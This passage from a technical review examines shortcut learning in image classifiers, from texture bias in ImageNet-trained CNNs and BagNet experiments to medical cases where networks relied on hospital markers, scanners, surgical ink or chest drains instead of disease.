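Geirhos and colleagues next asked whether the training images caused the bias. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from about 79,000. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the class, but the main contours mostly remain.

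An ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-five accuracy of only 16.4% on stylised images, compared with 92.9% on normal photographs. Top-five accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring answers. After training on stylised images, it reached 79.0% on stylised images and 82.6% on normal ones. The last figure somewhat overstates the method's success, because the network had already been trained on normal ImageNet photographs. But its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, so the design of a ResNet-50 does not force it to rely on texture.

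They also reported that a network trained on both kinds of image, and then again on normal ones, gave the correct top answer for 76.7% of ImageNet images, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary version. Using it as the basis of an object detector raised the mean average precision on VOC 2007 from 70.7 to 75.1. Training on both kinds together also lowered an error score for 15 types of image damage, such as noise, fog and blur, from 76.7 to 69.3.

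Geirhos and colleagues attribute this robustness to the use of shape, since rain or noise spoils a texture more easily than an outline. But their network trained only on stylised images, which had a shape bias of 81%, scored 77.3 on the same damage test, slightly worse than the ordinary network. The greater variety of the combined training set may have helped more than shape did. Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues made a similar argument in 2021, after finding that stylised training images can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

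### A bag of visual words with learned features

How far can a classifier get on ImageNet without any knowledge of overall shape? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot have such knowledge. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which most of the filters cover a single position instead of 3 by 3, so that no unit in the last convolutional layer receives input from more than a small square window. The network turns each window into 2,048 learned features, multiplies them by a list of weights for each class, and averages the results over all windows:

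score for class c = average over windows p of (w_c · features of p)

A BagNet averages the scores of its windows, so moving a window's contents elsewhere in the picture leaves the average the same. Like the 2004 classifier of Csurka and colleagues, it therefore doesn't use their arrangement. But a BagNet learns its features instead of using SIFT, and it scores each window directly instead of first assigning it to a visual word.

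The table gives the top-five accuracy, in per cent, that Geirhos and colleagues measured. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Network | Window, in pixels | Share of the picture | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | whole picture | 100% | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 2.2% | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 0.6% | 80.3 | 29.3 |
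| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 0.2% | 70.0 | 10.0 |

With windows of 17 by 17 pixels, a BagNet matches AlexNet. The best systems with engineered features, including Fisher vectors, had reached about 75% accuracy. A network that ignores how patches are arranged closes about two thirds of the gap between those systems and a ResNet-50. Most of the progress on ImageNet could therefore, in principle, have come from better descriptions of small patches, without better modelling of how they fit together. The stylised images show the limits of this strategy, because BagNet accuracy falls steeply on them, while ResNet-50 accuracy falls by 14 points.

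ImageNet is thus a poor test of whether a classifier recognises objects by their shape. Pinto and colleagues had shown much the same for Caltech 101 with a bank of fixed filters. The result is weaker evidence about texture, because a window of 33 by 33 pixels can contain an eye or a beak, which are small shapes rather than textures.

A BagNet's score is a plain average, so anyone can see exactly how much each window contributed without an explanation method such as LRP. The strongest evidence for "tench", a kind of fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Rows of keys counted as evidence for "typewriter" but also led to confusion with handheld computers.

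Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks work the same way by blanking out patches of a picture, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effect of blanking several well-separated patches is exactly the sum of their separate effects. By the same logic, a picture of five loose wheels would score higher for "bike" than a picture of a bicycle. VGG-16 came close to this rule for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks departed from it. VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when the researchers scrambled the pictures into textures. The scrambling method doesn't work for ResNets, so the evidence that a network acts as a bag of visual words is strong for VGG-16 but weaker for its successors.

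Engineered features didn't prevent reliance on texture either, since the Fisher vector system used wool to recognise sheep. None of these studies tested a HOG or Fisher vector classifier on cue-conflict images, so they don't show whether the move to learned features raised or lowered texture bias.

### The effect of routine training choices

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. They trained networks on cue-conflict images, whose shape and texture belong to different classes, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The cleanest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so both tasks were equally solvable. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small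 one. Texture bias therefore seemed to come from ordinary ImageNet training.

One suspected cause of texture bias was the routine practice of training on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of the image. A small crop of a cat shows plenty of fur but little of its outline. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on centre crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

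They then kept the random crops and added changes that resemble natural variation in how things look. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The middle columns give the percentage of cue-conflict images that the network classified by shape and by texture.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | By shape | By texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
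| Distorted colours | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Changes applied more often | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Three times as much training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The final network classified images by shape more often than by texture, although it had not trained on any painted images. Its accuracy on drawings of the ImageNet classes was 30.5%, compared with 22.4% for the standard network, but it lost 5.5 points on ordinary photographs. A developer who chose training settings by their ImageNet score would have rejected most of these changes and kept the texture bias.

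Hermann and colleagues also found that the networks contained more information about shape than they used. They froze a trained AlexNet and fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of its last convolutional layer. The classifier correctly identified the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%. Accuracy for shape fell in later layers, so the final part of the network seems to discard shape information that earlier layers extracted.

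### Larger models and models trained on captions

Later models have much higher shape-bias scores. Many of them are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to let the computation for each patch draw on all the others. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, the highest for any model up to then. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues studied language models that accept images as input, and found that changing only the wording of the question could move one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, so the score is not a fixed property of the model's vision.

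Results from Hermann and colleagues suggest that training is a more likely explanation for the giant transformers' shape bias than attention, even though attention connects distant parts of an object. In a small-scale test, they replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with a local form of attention and trained it in the same way. Its shape bias was 20.2%, against 23.2% for the version with convolutions. The giant transformers also differ from a ResNet-50 in size and training images.

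The trend is also less uniform than the record scores suggest. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran the cue-conflict test on three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and three of DINOv2, a family trained without captions or labels. All three DINOv2 models clearly favoured shape, but only one of the OpenCLIP models did.

### Objections to the cue-conflict images

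Kim and colleagues give these results as one reason to distrust the test. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People often couldn't tell what the texture was supposed to be, and someone who sees a cat covered in unidentifiable squiggles will naturally answer "cat". The human score of 95.9% may therefore overstate how strongly people prefer shape when both cues are clear.

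The ratio's second fault is that it ignores how often a network recognises either shape or texture. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. In Hermann and colleagues' data, a ResNet-50 that first learned to tell which way up a picture was had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. Yet it recognised hardly more shapes, 14.2% against 13.5%. The ratio was higher because the network recognised far fewer textures, 29.8% against 48.2%. The gains in the table above do reflect better shape recognition. Colour changes, blur and noise together raised the share of images in which the network recognised the shape from 11.7% to 20.1%, and the full set of changes raised it to 38.3%.

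Kim and colleagues also object that the networks had trained on 1,000 classes but could answer with only a few preselected categories. With a free choice, the CNNs they tested gave, on average, the right shape for 4% of cue-conflict images and the right texture for 21%. With the limited choice, the figures were 20% and 30%. The objection is fair for absolute scores, but it doesn't explain away the texture bias, because on those averages the shape bias would be 16% with a free choice and 40% with a limited one.

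Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. The transferred texture also includes colours and small shapes, such as pieces of chair. The icons that participants clicked on in the original experiment showed silhouettes, which may have nudged the participants towards shape.

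To replace the cue-conflict images, Kim and colleagues made 6,000 pictures that each present one cue as purely as possible. The pictures cover ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten recognized mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A model's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the right label in the model's ranking of all its classes. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 showed almost no preference between the cues, with a texture preference of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Among networks of that design, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both cues. The new pictures are clearer than the old ones, but the measured balance between shape and texture now depends on which twenty categories the researchers picked.

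### Preference and reliance

Even a perfect set of cue-conflict images would measure only a classifier's preference, meaning which cue decides its answer when the cues disagree. Measuring its reliance on a cue requires testing how much accuracy it loses on ordinary images when that cue is missing.

A classifier can prefer texture whenever texture and shape conflict, yet still recognize an object from either cue alone. Suppose a classifier adds up points for each class, with 3 points for a matching outline and 4 for a matching texture. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "cat" and 4 for "elephant", so the classifier follows texture in every such conflict and has a shape bias of 0%. But blurring away a normal cat's fur still leaves "cat" ahead by 3 points to 0, and destroying its outline instead leaves "cat" ahead by 4 to 0.

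Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on each cue by feature suppression, which means weakening one cue and recording the loss of accuracy. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from the 16 categories of the cue-conflict test. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of names instead of icons.

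The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each classifier kept.

| Classifier | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
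| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that this dependence may have been mistaken for texture bias in 2018. The two rows for ResNet-50 use the same network, so they support Hermann and colleagues' view that training matters more than design. However, modern training recipes may have prepared the network for this particular test. Burgert and colleagues point out that some recipes blank out squares of the picture, which resembles cutting it into tiles.

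The figures are a weaker rebuttal than the paper's title suggests. When the filter weakened texture, the standard ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. The model therefore relied on texture far more than people do, although it relied even more on local shape.

Shuffling tiles is also an odd way to remove shape, because the joins between tiles create edges that were not in the photograph. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 36 tiles is about 37 pixels wide, so a window of 33 by 33 pixels fits inside a tile in only about 2% of its possible positions. A BagNet-33, which uses windows of this size and ignores their arrangement, would therefore have a false edge in nearly every window. A network could fail on such pictures because the joins disrupt its small-scale features, whether those are textures or pieces of contour.

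When tested with the same method, networks that classify satellite and aerial photographs depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, which makes sense for classes such as fields and housing. On several sets of medical images, networks depended more on colour.

### Matching the damage

Comparing the losses is fair only if the two manipulations do similar damage. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. These percentages come from different scales, but they suggest that the shuffling damaged shape much more than the filter damaged texture.

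Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They computed engineered features for each picture, based on wavelets, which measure detail at several scales and directions. In a space derived from these features, they compared how far the 16 categories lie apart (S_B) with how widely the pictures scatter within each category (S_W). The ratio J = S_B / S_W is high when the categories are easy to separate. The damage done by a manipulation is then

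SDI = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If blurring halves the ratio, for instance, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and warped them smoothly to disrupt shape, at many strengths, and compared the results at equal SDI. All five CNNs, including ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping. This suggests they relied more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had found. Vision transformers were generally more robust than CNNs to both manipulations.

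Besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues changed the manipulations themselves. They replaced tile shuffling with warping, which creates no false edges, and the bilateral filter with an ordinary blur, which also softens contours. Because blurring removes some local shape along with texture, part of the performance loss attributed to missing texture may come from missing shape. Without a run of the original manipulations at equal SDI, it remains unclear how much of the reversal comes from the matching.

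The scale is also open to question. It uses wavelet features to measure how much of a category survives, and a network or a person may lose more or less than those features do. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the space to the same 800 unaltered pictures they used as the baseline, after reducing each picture to as many as 512 numbers. With so few pictures per number, some of the original separation is probably due to chance, and almost any alteration would reduce it. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends.

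Researchers could use a more natural scale by choosing strengths of blurring and warping that reduce human accuracy equally, and then comparing how much accuracy the networks lose. Burgert and colleagues' settings were far from balanced in this sense, since people lost 2% of their accuracy with the filter and 24% with the 36 tiles.

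## Shortcuts in medical imaging, before and after release

Shortcuts can do more harm in medical software than in a laboratory experiment because doctors act on the software's output. Some of this software was on sale well before AlexNet, so medical imaging also provides evidence of how engineered features performed after release.

### Mammography software from 1998 onward

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms (breast X-rays). The software marks suspicious places for a radiologist to check. Programs of that period relied largely on engineered features to detect signs that radiologists look for, such as clusters of calcifications, which appear as tiny bright specks.

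The approval followed promising results on test sets of mammograms. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported how the software did in practice, using data on 222,135 women screened at 43 centres between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres had adopted it, and all seven used the same product, ImageChecker. These are their results before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer whom radiologists cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% |
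| Cancers that radiologists flagged | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With the software, 30 more of every 1,000 women without cancer were called back for further tests. The rise in flagged cancers amounts to about 6 of the 156 cancers in the later period, which could easily be chance. Fenton and colleagues also compared all 43 centres by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. After they adjusted for differences between patients and radiologists, the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

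An editorial published with the study called the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. In Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*, Fenton regretted that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits. The software continued to spread, and *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* puts its use at 5% of US digital screening mammograms in 2003 and 83% in 2012.

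Other evidence was more favourable. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial with 31,057 women in which one radiologist using the software found 87.2% of the cancers and two radiologists without it found 87.7%, so the software could roughly replace a second reader. But in 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues, using data on more than 320,000 women, again found no gain in accuracy from adding the software to ordinary practice.

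One likely reason is the number of false marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, of which 31 were cancers that earlier screening had missed. The software marked 2.8 places per case on average and marked at least one place in 82% of the cases without cancer. With its help, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer instead of 16.9%.

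Good results on test sets had failed to predict performance in practice years before hospitals used systems with learned features. This is not evidence of a shortcut, however. Nobody showed that ImageChecker relied on a spurious cue, and part of the harm came from how radiologists responded to its marks.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) said they knew of no earlier study that had tested whether networks for reading X-rays work at hospitals that supplied no training images. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Following a well-known research model, they trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to recognise pneumonia.

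The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its images came from portable machines used for people too ill to go to the radiology department. Its labelling program also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test images.

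| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, but 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. The pooled AUC can be higher because it also compares images from different hospitals. It measures how often an image with pneumonia is ranked above one without. In about 73% of the pooled pairs, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right. In about 25% of pairs, both images are from the same hospital, so the rule produces a tie, which counts as half. It gets the remaining 2% wrong. Its AUC should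 therefore be about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians put in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions into which the network divided a picture were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

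To test whether the pneumonia network used this information, the researchers drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
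| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The five networks rank in reverse order on the Indiana test compared with the internal test. A developer who had only images from the two training hospitals would have picked the network that did worst on the Indiana images. The Indiana results are uncertain because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, but the internal gains from unequal pneumonia rates are too large to be due to chance.

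In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana as well, so these results don't show that pooling data from several hospitals does harm. The network's internal AUC of 0.931 was misleading mainly because a new hospital would get about 0.815.

The problem can also occur within a single hospital. A network correctly classified all 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set as coming from either Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference between the two sets of images only when they looked through them afterwards. The networks were research prototypes built for the study.

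### Hip fractures and the scanner

A year later the same group looked for cues within a single hospital system. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. Each image also had data about the patient, such as age, weight and whether they had recently fallen, and about the process, such as the scanner and whether a doctor had marked the order as urgent.

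Their classifier detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Using the same image features, it identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. To find out what the fracture predictions relied on, they kept the classifier unchanged and selected a new set of test images. They matched each of 207 images with a fracture to one without a fracture from a patient who was similar in certain respects. Matching patients by scanner, for example, made the mix of scanners the same in both groups, so the scanner no longer helped predict a fracture.

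| How the researchers chose the images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight and symptoms | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, urgency and other process facts | 0.52 |

In the last row, the classifier did no better than guessing. Matching by age and sex alone, the more common precaution, would have revealed almost nothing.

The design of this classifier made such a result likely. To save time, Badgeley and colleagues used a network already trained on everyday photographs instead of training one on hip X-rays. They reduced its 2,048 features to the ten combinations that varied most from image to image, then trained a simple classifier on those. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A fracture changes a small part of the image, so most of the evidence for it was probably lost before the data reached the classifier.

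They ran the same kind of test on a network that William Gale and colleagues had trained on X-rays of emergency patients in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching. This network cropped each image to the hip joint and examined the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, whereas the Mount Sinai images had been shrunk whole to 299 by 299. It had also trained on many more fractures. The Australian test was less strict because fewer recorded facts were available to match on, but the result is good evidence that a network can detect hip fractures on X-rays without this shortcut.

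Even an accurate shortcut can mislead a doctor. If a score is high partly because the network has picked up signs that the patient fell, a doctor who knows about the fall and treats the score as separate evidence counts the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the classifier's score with the patient's details as if they were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A model that took the overlap into account reached 0.86.

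Both hip networks were research prototypes. Badgeley and colleagues mention OsteoDetect, a fracture detector that was already a product, but did not test it.

### Surgical ink and a melanoma classifier on the market

Before removing a suspicious mole, doctors often mark the skin around it with violet ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how the ink affected a commercial convolutional network for recognising melanoma, which was approved as a medical device in Europe.

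They used 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas and 107 harmless moles, and gave the network three versions of each. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Images | Melanomas recognised, of 23 | Harmless moles called melanoma, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped to remove it | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

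With ink in the picture, the network classified more than half of the harmless moles as melanomas. Differences between patients or hospitals can't explain the result, because the lesions are the same in every row. The probable cause is that doctors mark the moles they are worried about, so ink was associated with melanoma in the training images.

The network also gave fewer false alarms on cropped pictures (3) than on pictures that never had ink (17). Something besides ink in the surrounding skin may therefore have caused false alarms, although cropping also made the mole fill more of the frame.

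The ink mostly caused false positives, which could have led to the removal of harmless moles. It did not make the network miss melanomas in this small sample. Running the same test before release would have required only a pen and some harmless moles. A doctor who had been warned could avoid the problem by photographing the mole before marking it.

### Chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors usually treat a serious one with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a network might learn to recognise the tube, which is much easier to see than the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

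Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, compared pneumothorax detection in chest X-rays with and without a chest drain, using the public NIH collection. A radiologist labelled the test images that showed a drain. About 80% of the images with a pneumothorax did, so most of these patients were already being treated. A research network detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87 overall and 0.94 when there was a drain, but 0.77 for patients without one, who still need a diagnosis.

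The figure of 0.77 matters to a hospital whatever caused the gap, but the gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. Doctors put drains in for larger collapses, which may also be easier to see. However, *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) lists a later study that also found that drains affect the classification of pneumothorax.

Unlike a network that relies on hospital identity, one that recognises chest drains could do well in external validation at any number of hospitals, because doctors use drains everywhere. Its reliance on drains becomes apparent only when someone separates treated from untreated patients, which the labels in the public collection did not do.

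### COVID-19 radiographs

In 2020, researchers trying to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had few positive images. Many took these from one new collection and the negative images from an older collection made elsewhere. This was an extreme case of the unequal design that Zech and colleagues had tested. When all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, a model can classify them correctly using any feature that distinguishes the sources.

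Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, built two datasets in this way and trained networks on each. The AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same sources. When they tested each network on the other dataset, the AUC fell to about 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other.

Heatmaps highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, so that they could see what it changed. It altered text markers and the appearance of the shoulders as well as the lungs. Shoulder position depends on how a patient stands or lies for the X-ray, which often differs between a clinic and a ward.

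DeGrave and colleagues tested research models, not products. They pointed out that external validation can miss such cues. If sicker patients also lie down for their X-rays at the new hospital, posture remains a useful cue, and the network stays accurate without recognising the disease.

### Race, beans and beer

Radiologists could recognise each of these cues once someone had pointed it out, but not the signal that Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (2022). They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists can't tell from an X-ray. The networks' AUC on chest X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

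The researchers tested several explanations but did not find the cue the networks used. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still predict race after filters had removed so much detail that people could hardly recognise the picture as an X-ray.

In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research* (2024), Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling chose prediction targets that a knee X-ray could not show. They trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a large US arthritis study to predict whether a person avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

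Diet varies with sex, age, race and region, and networks can detect these traits in an X-ray, or at least detect which clinic took it. In a hypothetical study with two clinics of equal size, 70% of patients avoid beer at one and 30% at the other. If patients are ranked by clinic alone, then among pairs of one patient who avoids beer and one who doesn't, 49% are ranked correctly, 9% are ranked wrongly and 42% are tied. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUC of 0.70, nearly the figure for beer.

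The researchers trained the knee networks only to demonstrate shortcut learning. The targets were so absurd that readers could tell the networks had used a shortcut. If the networks had instead predicted future knee pain with an AUC of 0.73, few readers would have suspected one.

### Why encoding an attribute doesn't prove its use

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race from medical images, which shows that the images contain this information and that a network can extract it. The result leaves open whether networks trained to diagnose disease rely on it.

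Take a network whose last layer has two features, one for cloudy patches in the lungs (h₁) and one for the hospital (h₂). It computes

pneumonia score = 4h₁ + 0h₂

A second classifier trained on these features can identify the hospital perfectly. But changing h₂ doesn't change the score, so the network encodes the hospital without using it.

Networks encode a great deal of information that they don't need for their task. For example, features learned from everyday photographs could be used to identify which scanner had taken a hip image. The hospital was detectable in all five training sets that Zech and colleagues drew. But when pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals, and there was no sign that information about the hospital had improved its performance.

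To show that a model's diagnosis uses an attribute, researchers have to break the link between the attribute and the disease and see whether the diagnosis becomes less accurate, or change only the attribute and see whether the model's score changes. Zech and colleagues broke the link in the training images, and Badgeley and colleagues broke it in the test images. Winkler and colleagues changed the attribute. Nobody can yet change race alone in an X-ray, because nobody knows what in the image to alter.

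Ben Glocker and colleagues argued in 2023 that training a second classifier on a diagnostic network's features can't establish what the network uses, and they recommended combining several methods, including resampled test sets. ShorT, another indirect test, varies how strongly a network encodes an attribute and checks whether its diagnoses become less fair as the encoding gets stronger. If they do, that is much better evidence of a shortcut than the encoding alone.

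### Covering up the organ

A network that diagnoses lung disease from the lungs should fail when they are covered. Sourget and colleagues tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, using lung outlines drawn by a program. They trained research networks on five versions of the images: complete, with the lungs blacked out along their outline, with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, with only the area inside the outline visible, and with only the rectangle visible.

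With the rectangle blacked out in both training and testing, the AUC was still at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. Simple classifiers given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks were using more than those three facts. A radiology resident with five years of experience found 2 of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs.

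More surprisingly, networks trained on complete images did better on pictures without lungs than on pictures with only lungs. The method may explain part of this, because keeping only the lungs leaves a mostly black picture unlike anything in the training set and removes other places where some disease shows, such as the heart and the space around the lungs. But it can't explain how networks trained without the rectangle learned to detect pneumonia. Sourget and colleagues mention other researchers who found that COVID-19 classifiers, too, could still tell healthy images from the rest without the lungs.

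The researchers used SHAP, an explanation method related to LIME, and it often highlighted pacemakers as evidence for an enlarged heart. Pacemakers are a recognizable cue, but in the pictures without lungs, SHAP highlighted areas near the edge where the researchers could see nothing of interest.

They repeated the masking on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, with networks trained to recognise glaucoma. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve where it leaves the eye, at a pale spot called the optic disc. It enlarges the cup, the hollow at the centre of the disc, so doctors compare the cup with the disc. The size of the disc itself is not a sign of the disease.

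| Images used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc blacked out | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc blacked out | 0.44 |

The networks did best with the disc alone and were close to guessing without it, which gave no sign of a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible area in the test images of eyes with glaucoma, but not in those of healthy eyes. The AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0, a perfect separation, so the network was evidently very sensitive to how large the disc appeared. The first round of masking did not reveal this, and a heatmap would not have either, because the cue lies inside the part that doctors look at.

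The researchers rightly call this only a possible spurious correlation. An enlarged mask also exposes a ring of tissue that was absent from the training images, and that ring may have triggered the response. The test is also weak evidence about networks trained on complete photographs, where no black surround traces the edge of the disc. If the shortcut is real, it would matter most for patients from populations whose discs are larger or smaller than those in the training set. Doctors are prone to a similar mistake and tend to overlook glaucoma in small discs.

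### Editing X-rays

Generative models allow smaller changes than masking does. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a chest X-ray and a short text, such as "right upper lobe mass", and returns the same chest with that disease added. The program partly covers the original with random noise, then removes the noise step by step, guided by the text. It uses an image generator that other researchers had trained on X-rays.

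Two radiologists checked 800 edited images. They judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases. Cooke and colleagues dropped the other two, emphysema and small nodules.

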